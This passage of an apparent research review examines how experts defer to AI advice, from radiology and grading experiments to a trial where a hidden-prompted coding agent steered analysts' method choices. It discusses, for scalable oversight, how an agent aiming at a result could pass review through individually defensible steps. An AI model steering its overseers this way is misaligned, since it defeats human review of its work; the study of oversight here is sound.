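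Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) ran an experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The experimenters randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or an AI grading system, with equal probability, and independently randomized whether it was too harsh or too lenient, also with equal probability. The student had four of five answers right in the harsh version, for a fair mark of 8, and one right in the lenient version, for a fair mark of 2. A list beside the exercise showed which answers were right and wrong. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the experimenters measured how far it was from the fair mark.

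When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had suggested it missed the fair mark by 1.39 points on average, and those who thought an AI had suggested it missed by 1.59 points. The difference of 0.20 points is about 14 per cent of the 1.39-point error. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county, the difference was 0.30 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22 per cent of that error.

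These numbers mostly support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. The suggested mark was off by three points, and teachers who were told it came from a colleague kept almost half of that error in their own marks. Those who were told it came from an AI kept roughly another tenth. The experiment had no group that marked the work without a suggestion, so some of the teachers might have missed the fair mark anyway. Still, the AI label added fairly little to an already large error, and anyone who had seen only the AI group would have attributed all of it to automation bias.

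The label made no detectable difference when the suggested mark was too lenient. Teachers missed the fair mark by 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label. The confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so this half of the experiment alone cannot rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both halves together, the effect of the AI label was significantly larger for harsh marks.

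To find out why, they asked the teachers, after the marking, to rate the grader's ability, intentions, reasoning, responsibility and fairness on a scale from −5 to +5. Teachers generally rated the AI below the colleague, by around two points on several of these qualities when the mark was lenient. They rated the colleague higher when the mark was lenient than when it was harsh, but rated the AI about the same either way, so they had less reason to prefer the colleague when the mark was harsh. Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." Goulas and colleagues also cite older research in which people took harsh reviewers to be more competent.

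The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the asymmetry. Perceived ability accounts for 73 per cent of the AI label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for 47 per cent, but these shares overlap because the analysis tested each quality separately. Teachers rated the grader after choosing a mark, so someone who had let the 5 stand may have rated the grader generously to be consistent with that choice. The paper also reports that teachers considered human graders more able than the AI even when the mark was harsh, which contradicts the analysis, because perceived ability can explain the effect only if the AI label made the grader seem more able.

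If strictness makes an AI more credible, overseers will examine its criticism less carefully than its praise. That would be a problem for methods in which one AI lists the faults in another's work, although a school exercise is very different from that setting.

For harsh marks, the AI label widened the gap by 0.49 points among teachers who described themselves as good with technology and by 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate. The effect was close to zero among teachers with only a first degree and those less comfortable with technology, though Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these groups' confidence intervals overlap. The teachers as a whole disliked the idea of AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, they rated their willingness to let an AI grade at −1.0 on average and its ethical acceptability at −1.3. They still corrected the AI's harsh marks less than a colleague's,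 so asking professionals whether they trust AI is a poor way to find out whether they defer to it.

The checklist helps isolate the effect of the label, but it also makes this a weak test of expertise, because anyone could work out the fair mark by counting up to five. Experts should have a larger advantage when they can see something in the evidence that other people cannot.

### Whether experience protects radiologists

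Radiology provides the best comparisons of experts with novices, because both can read the same images with the same wrong advice. In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Before rating each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

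*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers checked the same 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly and the share of these false-alarm brain scans that each group called unremarkable.

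| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans called unremarkable, no AI | Scans called unremarkable, false AI alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the inexperienced ones, but still got over half wrong. In the aneurysm experiment, false alarms from the AI did not change how often the very experienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable, but this result is based on only 30 ratings per group.

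The mammogram figures probably exaggerate the harm from wrong advice. They compare one set of mammograms that had correct suggestions with another set that had wrong ones, and the second set may have been harder to read. The suggestions also didn't come from a real AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, therefore cautions against applying the figures directly to everyday practice.

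Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, read them again with a commercial AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The AI marked suspicious regions and gave each a score. The experimenters had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they identified, fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI.

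The set also included 14 normal cases in which the AI had marked something. The readers correctly judged 39 per cent of these cases normal with the AI, up from 21 per cent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one case in which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided, but only two did after the AI had marked three regions. The AI scored those regions 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the readers may have found these low scores reassuring.

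Both changes could also have happened regardless of what the AI did. If the readers had become more reluctant to call anything suspicious by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The study cannot rule this out, because everyone read the cases unaided first and no group read them twice without AI.

Other evidence also suggests that professionals are more likely to be misled when an AI misses a problem than when it raises a false alarm. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied an early tool that marked possible cancers on mammograms. Their 60 cases included 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had missed. Twenty readers with the tool found 52 per cent of the cancers, while 19 other readers without it found 68 per cent.

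Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those, readers with the tool found 33 per cent of the cancers on unmarked films, while readers without it found 54 per cent. Where the tool had marked the wrong place, the difference was smaller, with 55 per cent found with the tool and 67 per cent without it. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. But 12 of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it, so a difference in qualifications is unlikely to explain why the group with the tool did worse.

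They suggest two ways in which a film with no AI marks could mislead a reader. The reader may stop searching too soon, or may notice something odd but decide that it is harmless because the tool has not marked it. Taib and colleagues tracked their readers' eyes and found slightly fewer fixations per second on the cancers that the AI missed, 0.44 compared with 0.47 unaided. That change seems too small to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity, which makes the second mechanism more plausible. A reader misled in the second way had the expertise to find the abnormality but deferred to the tool.

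A false alarm is easier for an expert to catch than a missed fault because it gives them something to inspect. The same applies when an overseer asks one AI to check another's work. Experience may help the overseer dismiss bad objections without helping much with faults that neither AI mentions.

### The most skilled readers

A re-analysis of the trial that preceded Alberdi's experiment suggests that a tool may harm the best readers' decisions the most. In the original trial, 50 professionals read 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, once with the tool and once without. On average, the tool made no significant difference. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for opposite effects that might have cancelled out. They measured each reader's unaided skill as the share of cancers the reader recalled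 for further tests minus the share of normal cases the reader recalled by mistake.

The tool raised the sensitivity of the 44 less skilled readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers. On the 15 harder cancers, it lowered the sensitivity of the six most skilled readers by 14.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). Unaided, these six had found 40 per cent of the hard cancers and the other readers 29 per cent, so the loss was larger than their unaided advantage.

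Requarth cites this result as evidence that expertise does not protect people from a machine's influence, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing line between the groups after seeing where the effect appeared, and describe their analysis as exploratory. Readers also got into the top six by scoring well without the tool, presumably partly through luck, so their scores with it were likely to be lower even if the tool had no effect. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this had much influence, because unaided skill and unaided sensitivity were not significantly correlated, but the correlation narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.08$). They also looked separately at the cancers that the tool had marked correctly and those it had not, and found no significant effect on the skilled readers in either set. If wrong advice hurt these readers, the effect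 should have appeared in the cancers that the tool had not marked correctly.

On the whole, the within-study comparisons therefore suggest that experience helps people resist wrong advice. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists and the experienced aneurysm readers resisted it better than novices did, and only the re-analysis suggests the opposite. Taib's readers show that people with 14 years of practice can still make many errors, but that experiment had no novices to compare them with.

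### Clinicians and lay people in dermatology

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied people much further apart in knowledge. TechFeed reports samples of 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The experimenters showed them pictures of skin conditions with an AI's prediction and its confidence in that prediction. They also showed some of them similar images, a heat map of the regions that had most influenced the AI, or an explanation written by a language model.

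Lay people became more accurate with AI, but largely because they deferred to a system that was usually right. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they trusted the language model's explanations whether right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. The written explanations produced the most deference and left people more confident in their wrong answers. People who did worst without help deferred the most.

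The physicians did best when shown only the prediction, and the language model's explanations helped them least. Wrong predictions did not mislead them. Xu attributes this to clinicians already having a diagnosis in mind and checking the AI against it, while lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

The experts and novices did different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable. Lay people had to say whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had the harder job of listing the diseases that might explain a skin condition. When the AI was wrong, a lay person had to reject its answer to be right, but a physician could add its wrong suggestion to the list and still include the right disease. Some of the physicians' resilience could therefore come from the task.

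Xu and colleagues found that wrong AI suggestions led to worse results in both groups, including the physicians, when the suggestions came before participants had made their own diagnosis. This fits Xu's explanation, since a clinician who sees the AI's answer first may have no diagnosis of their own to check it against.

Physicians in Xu and colleagues' study benefited from AI advice even when it was wrong, while those in Qazi and colleagues' Pakistani trial did worse when the advice contained planted errors. Both findings can be true because Xu and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice, while Qazi and colleagues compared it with right advice. If a physician's score rose two points with wrong advice and ten with right advice, wrong advice would seem to help in the first study and harm in the second.

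### Whether people check a better AI less

The experiments so far vary whether the advice is right on a given case. For scalable oversight, it is at least as important to know what happens when the AI is better overall. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications. Some worked without AI, and the rest received recommendations from either a higher- or lower-quality AI.

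Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to pick the candidate the AI recommended. Those with the worse AI put in more effort and got better at working with it over time. Most of the effect came from the more experienced recruiters.

Checking a better AI less can be sensible, but in this experiment the recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the weaker one. If every recruiter had simply copied the AI, the group with the better AI would have been more accurate, so the recruiters with the weaker AI must have added enough judgement of their own to more than make up the difference. This is the clearest experimental evidence that improving an AI can make an expert's contribution worse, though it comes from one experiment, with an AI that gave recommendations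 and could not argue for them.

The mammography experiments hint at a similar effect of reputation. All the readers who used the tool in Alberdi's experiment had learned in the earlier trial that it found most cancers. Nobody told them that it would miss two-thirds of the cancers in the new set. Of the ten who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had become more useful because fewer were distracting. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that readers adjust their vigilance to the number of misses they expect. Similarly, Dratsch and colleagues gave readers ten correct suggestions before introducing errors. But neither experiment included a group that had learned to expect a bad AI, so they cannot show how much the good record contributed.

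Users who come to trust an AI on one kind of task can also fail to notice that it is less accurate on another. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to GPT-4. The consultants with GPT-4 worked better and faster on a range of ordinary tasks. But on a business problem that the experimenters had designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without AI.

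That last comparison is with people who worked without AI, so unlike the trial with Pakistani physicians, it shows that access to AI made professionals perform worse. The study is out of date as a guide to which problems AI gets wrong. Repeating it with a current model would require a different problem, and experimenters would have more trouble finding one that they could solve and the model could not.

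### Experts who discount good advice

There is also good evidence that experts give machine advice too little weight. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared how people respond to advice from algorithms and from other people. Lay people generally gave more weight to a numerical estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. This comparison within one study is evidence against the fear that experts will be overawed.

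An article in Medical Economics reports that roughly three-quarters of studies on the subject find some aversion to algorithms, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. This is a second-hand summary, and much of the research on algorithm aversion concerns systems that gave a number with no supporting argument. An AI that explains itself fluently might meet less resistance, although the explanations in the dermatology study had little effect on physicians.

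Timing may explain part of the difference from the other experiments. Logg and colleagues asked people for their own estimate before showing them the advice, and professional forecasters who have just committed to a number have a reason to defend it. The physicians in Pakistan could read ChatGPT's recommendation before settling on a diagnosis, and the teachers saw the 5 out of 10 before they chose a mark.

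Physicians also fail to use good advice from language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians in family, internal or emergency medicine had an hour to work through up to six cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those with access to a language model alongside their usual resources and 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls the results "sobering for proponents of human–AI collaboration".

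The Pakistani trial left open how much of the 14-point gap between Qazi's groups was harm from the planted errors and how much was help that one group missed. Goh's result suggests that most of it was harm, because sound advice from a language model added only about two points to a physician's score. The inference is weak, because the two trials used different physicians and cases. Goh's physicians could also question a model as they liked, while Qazi's received ready-made recommendations, which may be easier to absorb.

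The same person can both ignore good advice and accept bad advice. For example, a physician might adopt half of the AI's correct diagnoses and half of its wrong ones. Making this physician more suspicious of AI would lead them to accept fewer wrong diagnoses, but also fewer correct ones.

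## Experiments with researchers on judgement calls and new ideas

The physicians and teachers in those trials faced questions with right answers, so experimenters could count how often wrong advice misled them. Many research decisions, such as how to analyse a data set or which new idea to pursue, have no right answer to check against.

### A coin flip behind the agent's advice

Herdağdelen and colleagues asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (working out from data whether one thing causes another) to do an analysis that took about an hour, using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. In the fictional scenario, a farming cooperative called Greenfields had offered its members a voluntary advisory service, and about 40 per cent had enrolled. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or end it, and considered it worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per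 cent. The board did not define productivity, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press report on the trial.

Each analyst had to make four analytical choices and then a recommendation. Turner reproduces the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
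| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

The comparison method matters because farms that enrolled may have been better run to begin with, so their higher yields don't prove that the advice worked. Difference-in-differences avoids this problem by comparing changes in yield. Suppose enrolled farms went from 5.0 to 5.35 tonnes per hectare, a rise of 7 per cent, while the others went from 4.6 to 4.83, a rise of 5 per cent. The estimated effect of the service is then 2 percentage points, which is below the board's threshold.

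Levels adjustment compares yields after the service began and statistically removes the influence of factors such as soil and farm size. The enrolled farms' yields are now about 11 per cent higher. If soil and size explain 6 points of that, the method attributes the other 5 to the service, which is above the threshold. Difference-in-differences assumes that yields in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the service, while levels adjustment assumes that the analyst has data on every difference that matters. The data can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

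A coin flip decided which method each participant's agent would favour. The agent's system prompt, a set of instructions the participant couldn't see, told it to argue for that method honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its view. Separate coin flips set its preferences on the other four decisions.

Participants chose the agent's preferred option in 86 per cent of the analytical choices, against 50 per cent expected by chance. By the subtraction described earlier, the effect of the agent's preference was 72 percentage points. These two figures describe the same behaviour. If nobody chose an option because the agent preferred the other one, participants followed the agent whichever way the coin fell in 72 per cent of the choices. They would have made the other 28 per cent the same way regardless, and the agent's preference matched half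 of those by chance, which brings the total to 86 per cent.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77 per cent of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side, and that many participants probably had no opinion yet. In 39 per cent of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

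Some participants committed to an opinion first. When the agent disagreed with them, they switched 60 per cent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed (which implies a rate of about 7 per cent when it agreed). So the agent changed existing opinions as well as supplying opinions to people who had none.

This result casts some doubt on Xu's explanation that physicians in the dermatology study resisted wrong predictions because they already had a diagnosis to check the AI against. The analysts also had a view, and most of them dropped it. But an analyst who switches between two defensible methods loses nothing obvious, unlike a physician who abandons a right diagnosis for a wrong one. The agent usually made the first suggestion, so the 60 per cent figure is probably based on a few dozen decisions at most.

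IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. This is weaker evidence about expertise than it sounds, because all 50 participants had passed a test of causal inference and so the trial compared experts who differed only slightly in expertise. They were also less senior than 新智元's headline suggests by calling them top experts. About 90 per cent rated themselves proficient or expert, but nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less.

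### How the choices led to a recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference for rolling out or discontinuing the service moved recommendations by 17 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant ($p = 0.069$). When it favoured a policy that conflicted with a participant's own estimate, the participant was 23 percentage points more likely to recommend against that estimate, also not a significant effect ($p = 0.110$).

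Neither result is good evidence that the agent had no effect. Each participant made four analytical choices but only one recommendation, so the trial had far less data on recommendations. An estimate of 17 points with that p-value is compatible with a true effect of roughly zero to 35 points.

The agent also influenced most of the analysis behind participants' recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 per cent of the rollout-or-discontinue recommendations using only the agent's four assigned preferences on the analytical choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

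The choices probably affect the recommendation by changing the estimate. Each could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the threshold was 3 to 4 per cent, so four coin flips could easily move an estimate across it. An honest analyst then recommends whatever the estimate supports. The 82 per cent figure is less secure than the 72-point effect, because it was not part of the registered plan and there were at most 50 recommendations to predict. But it helps explain the weak direct effect, since an analyst who would never let an AI tell them what to recommend can still let it choose the method that produces the recommendation.

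### Whether the analysts knew

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody guessed that its preferences had been fixed in advance. The participants who followed it every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

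Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted in 新智元, went too far in calling this a classic case of subconscious manipulation, because the agent stated its preference openly and gave honest reasons, which the participants read.

The gap between 77 and 15 per cent also has a more charitable explanation. People justifying a method usually give the reasons for it without saying where they first heard them. A statistician who learned about difference-in-differences from a textbook wouldn't normally mention the textbook. Some participants would also have used the standard arguments for a method without hearing them from the agent. Near-verbatim repetition is harder to explain this way, but not mentioning the agent doesn't prove that participants were unaware of its influence. The estate agents Requarth describes in The Transmitter provide stronger evidence of unawareness, because they denied that the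 listing price had influenced them.

Even on the charitable reading, a manager can't tell from the analysts' reports which choices they weighed for themselves. Asking them how much they relied on AI wouldn't help much if over half of them consider the recommendation their own.

### Whether following a defensible option is a fault

The participants may not have done anything wrong. They had about an hour, both options were defensible, and the agent gave real arguments. An analyst with no strong view can sensibly take the suggestion of a competent colleague who has one.

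The agent seems to have improved the work in other respects. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with AI, and that they took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used AI. These are small numbers (6 analyses out of 11 and 3 out of 50), and 新智元 says the 11 chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill. Still, a cooperative that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence might well end up with worse analyses.

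The strongest argument against the participants is that an option can be defensible in general and still be wrong for the client. Yield per hectare matters most if the cooperative is short of land, and yield per unit of cost matters most if it is short of cash. The board hadn't said which measure it needed, and working that out was part of the analyst's job. An analyst could also have reported both results and told the board that the answer depended on which measure it cared about. An analyst who never noticed the choice couldn't do this, and the board would receive a single figure that looked more certain than it was.

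Before putting his name to an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why the choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. That is a good test here. Participants could adopt the agent's preference and still pass, but only if they asked what the other option would have given. We can't tell from the trial how many would have passed, but it is a bad sign that they took no position and asked about no alternative in 39 per cent of decisions.

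For scalable oversight, the more serious worry is an agent that aims for a particular result. Suppose each of the four choices raises or lowers the estimate by one percentage point around a middle value of 3.5 per cent. The 16 possible analyses then range from −0.5 to 7.5 per cent. An agent that aims to get the service rolled out only has to favour the higher option each time, and every step will survive a review that looks for mistakes, because each option is defensible. In the trial the coin flips were independent, so the agent had no such aim. But the analysts followed it often enough that an agent with that aim would usually have achieved it.

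### Limits of the trial

The 72-point effect comes from an agent whose hidden prompt instructed it to argue for one side. An agent that set out both options fairly would presumably have had less influence. The effect is unclear in the most common situation, in which an agent picks a method while writing the code and never raises the question. Such an agent would not be trying to persuade anyone, but the analyst would also have less reason to notice that there was a choice to make.

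The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and a bad decision would not have harmed any real farmers. The participants knew the methods but were new to the subject. An agricultural economist might have firm views about yield per hectare that a general data analyst does not, and would have needed the agent's opinion less. This limits what we can conclude from the trial about experts who have spent years on one question. It matters less for people who move between fields, as many statisticians do.

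The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering late gives weaker protection against researchers choosing whichever analysis makes the result look best. I don't expect this to matter for the 72-point effect, because no reasonable choice of analysis could have produced an effect that large from nothing. It could matter for a result of borderline significance, like the one for the final recommendation.

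The trial also had no human adviser for comparison. A colleague who argued for the same randomly chosen options might have influenced the analysts just as much, as Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection to the physician trial would suggest. KIberblick compares the agent to whoever speaks first in a meeting and anchors the discussion. If that comparison is right, the effect has little to do with how impressive the AI seemed.

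However, copies of the same AI agent mostly share the same preferences, whereas colleagues differ in theirs. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran an agent with no assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs.

A rough calculation suggests how much more often analysts could agree if they used similar agents. Suppose analysts working alone would split evenly between two options on each of the four analytical choices. Two of them would then make the same four choices one time in 16. If both used agents with the same preferences and followed them as often as the participants did, each would pick the agents' preferred option 86 per cent of the time. They would then agree on all four choices about one time in three, although neither had learned anything from the other.

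Telling an AI agent what one believes may do little to vary its choices. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared AI coding agents with human researchers who had analysed the same question about immigration. The human researchers' estimates shifted in line with their own attitudes. When a prompt gave two AI agents an anti-immigration belief, each agent's average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

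That is partly good news, because researchers probably shouldn't let their politics determine their estimates. But an analyst who tells an agent their opinion and lets it do the rest may get much the same analysis as someone with the opposite opinion. A direct instruction about which method to favour can change the analysis, as the hidden prompts in the Greenfields trial evidently did.

### Experts who took the agent's work apart

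A smaller study had more encouraging results on how experts use an agent. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use one for half an hour while thinking aloud. Five were data scientists and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. The researchers classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on a survey of their data-science skills.

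The task came from a real hiring assessment for data scientists. Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. As stated in the instructions, the data don't record who left, so an analyst has to invent a stand-in for that information, for example by marking everyone who works long hours and has few meetings as a likely leaver.

If the model uses those same hours and meetings to predict who is marked, it will be right almost every time, because it is only relearning the rule that produced the marks. Statisticians call this label leakage. On its own, the agent (GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6) made this mistake and reported an accuracy of about 90 per cent or more, which doesn't show whether the model can predict who will resign.

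Experts more often broke the problem into parts, explored the data themselves and told the agent how to proceed. The four participants who reviewed its output critically were all experts. Novices more often pasted in the whole task and skimmed the result. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone what data their model used, how it defined a leaver and whether anything was circular. Experts scored 51 per cent on average and novices 22 per cent.

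This care meant that the experts finished less. Only two of the eight ended with a fully working analysis, compared with half of the novices. Participants who understood their work well completed 30 per cent of the required output on average, while those who understood it poorly completed 76 per cent. Two designers handed in complete notebooks but scored zero on understanding.

Fifteen participants got as far as training a model, and 11 of the models had the leak. None of those 11 people noticed it. They were four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices who trained a model, which is no real difference in a sample this small. Only two participants noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were expert data scientists.

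The study can't establish that deference caused this, because it had no group that did the main task without AI, and candidates for the real job had several days. Participants also missed a lot when they reviewed a flawed analysis on their own, with no agent to defer to. About 70 per cent noticed that it had wrongly excluded some employees, but nobody noticed that it discussed what a negative correlation would mean when the correlation was −0.005, which is practically zero. People seem to be bad at checking a written claim against the numbers behind it, whoever wrote it.

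The study does show that expertise helps only when people use it. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. One of them had given the whole job to three subagents (AI agents that the main agent directs) and ran out of time before reading the result. This participant told the researchers, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." People's involvement in the work correlated strongly with their understanding of it ($\rho = 0.73$, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank).

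Their attitude to AI was less informative. Those who trusted the agent more before the session were more confident in their output afterwards ($\rho = 0.68$), but their output was no better. Seven of the 12 novices overestimated how involved they would be, and none underestimated it. The experts predicted their involvement more accurately and, if anything, did more than they had predicted.

Ma and colleagues present these findings as a source of hypotheses, which is appropriate because the participants were 20 people from one company who rated their own expertise. The participants may also have been more careful than usual. One of the four critical reviewers said that data scientists now just look at the agent's summaries in their daily work, and that an unfamiliar dataset was a reason to start more manually.

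These results are compatible with the Greenfields trial. Ma and colleagues compared data scientists with designers, a far wider range of skill than in a group that had all passed the same test, so they were more likely to detect an effect of expertise. Careful checking may also help with circular models but do little to counter the pull of an AI's first suggestion. One expert, who had checked the work thoroughly and scored 100 per cent on understanding, still felt that pull and described being "more involved in what the AI has produced now" than in the original thought.

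### Rating ideas before anyone has tried them

Scientists also have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and AI systems now produce many ideas. A reviewer of a proposal has even less to check than a reviewer of an analysis. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 79 researchers in natural language processing to review project proposals without knowing whether each idea came from an AI or from another researcher in the field. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel, at about 5.6 out of 10 compared with 4.8 for the human ones.

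The reviewers didn't know which ideas came from a machine, so automation bias in the usual sense can't explain this result. If they rated the AI's ideas too generously, something in the proposals themselves impressed them. The human contributors wrote their ideas for the study and rated them as roughly average by their own standards, so the AI's ideas were not compared with the field's best work.

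An idea can seem novel because the reviewer hasn't read the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for plagiarism in 50 AI-written research proposals. The experts judged that 24 per cent of the proposals paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it, and the researchers whose work had been used confirmed these cases. Ordinary reviewers rate novelty based on what they happen to know, but these experts were told to look for sources, so they could check whether an idea was copied instead of relying on their impressions. The study doesn't show how many of the ideas in Si's experiment were copies.

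In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from the AI. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about the results, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. After execution, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

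Expert reviewers overrated the AI's proposals relative to the human ones, and other experts needed months of work to discover this. The ideas came from a 2024 model, so the result doesn't show how good AI's ideas are now. The reviewers' difficulty in judging proposals is more likely to last, because a better model will probably also write more convincing proposals for bad projects.

### How steady the ratings are

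Researchers who use expert ratings as a standard also assume that an expert would give the same rating again. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) tested this with 63 researchers at Duke University, 21 of them faculty. Each rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea in their own field, and did it again typically about three weeks later. They did not know the human-written idea would be the same both times.

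The two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if everyone repeated their rating exactly and about 0 if the two ratings were unrelated, was 0.59 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.76). On a scale from 0 to 10, the typical error in a single rating was 1.585 points. A change between two ratings contains the error of both, so a researcher's rating has to move by more than

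$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.585 \approx 4.4$$

points before one can be 95 per cent confident that their opinion has really changed. Someone who gives an idea 4 in March and 8 in April may just be inconsistent. Ratings of clarity were especially unstable, and those of originality somewhat less so.

The title's claim that judgement drifts is less well supported. Ratings rose by 0.44 points on average, but the confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no overall shift. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't explain the changes. Neither the time between sessions nor the rater's faculty status had a significant effect. They suggest that seeing a series of AI ideas may have changed what the researchers compared the human idea with, but their design can't isolate this effect.

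Si's comparison is still valid despite the noise, because errors in individual ratings tend to cancel out over many reviewers, so a gap of 0.8 points can be real even if no single reviewer could detect it reliably. But the noise makes one expert's approval of one idea weak evidence, which is a problem if a laboratory has one expert decide what its AI should work on next.

It is also a problem for training. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second round. The tuned evaluator agreed better with the first ratings, but the apparent improvement in its choices disappeared when they corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. They conclude that the AI had fitted a temporary standard. They may be right, but the correction relies on one noisy pair of ratings per person and has a margin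 of error of over half a point, so it could have hidden a small real improvement.

Any attempt to measure deference on research ideas will run into the same noise. If a scientist rates an idea, reads an AI's favourable opinion and then rates it two points higher, the change may not be deference, because many of Duke's scientists changed their ratings by as much without seeing an AI opinion. An experiment therefore needs a second group that rates the idea twice without seeing the AI's view, so that the researchers can subtract the changes that would have happened anyway.

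## Debate experiments with one adviser or two

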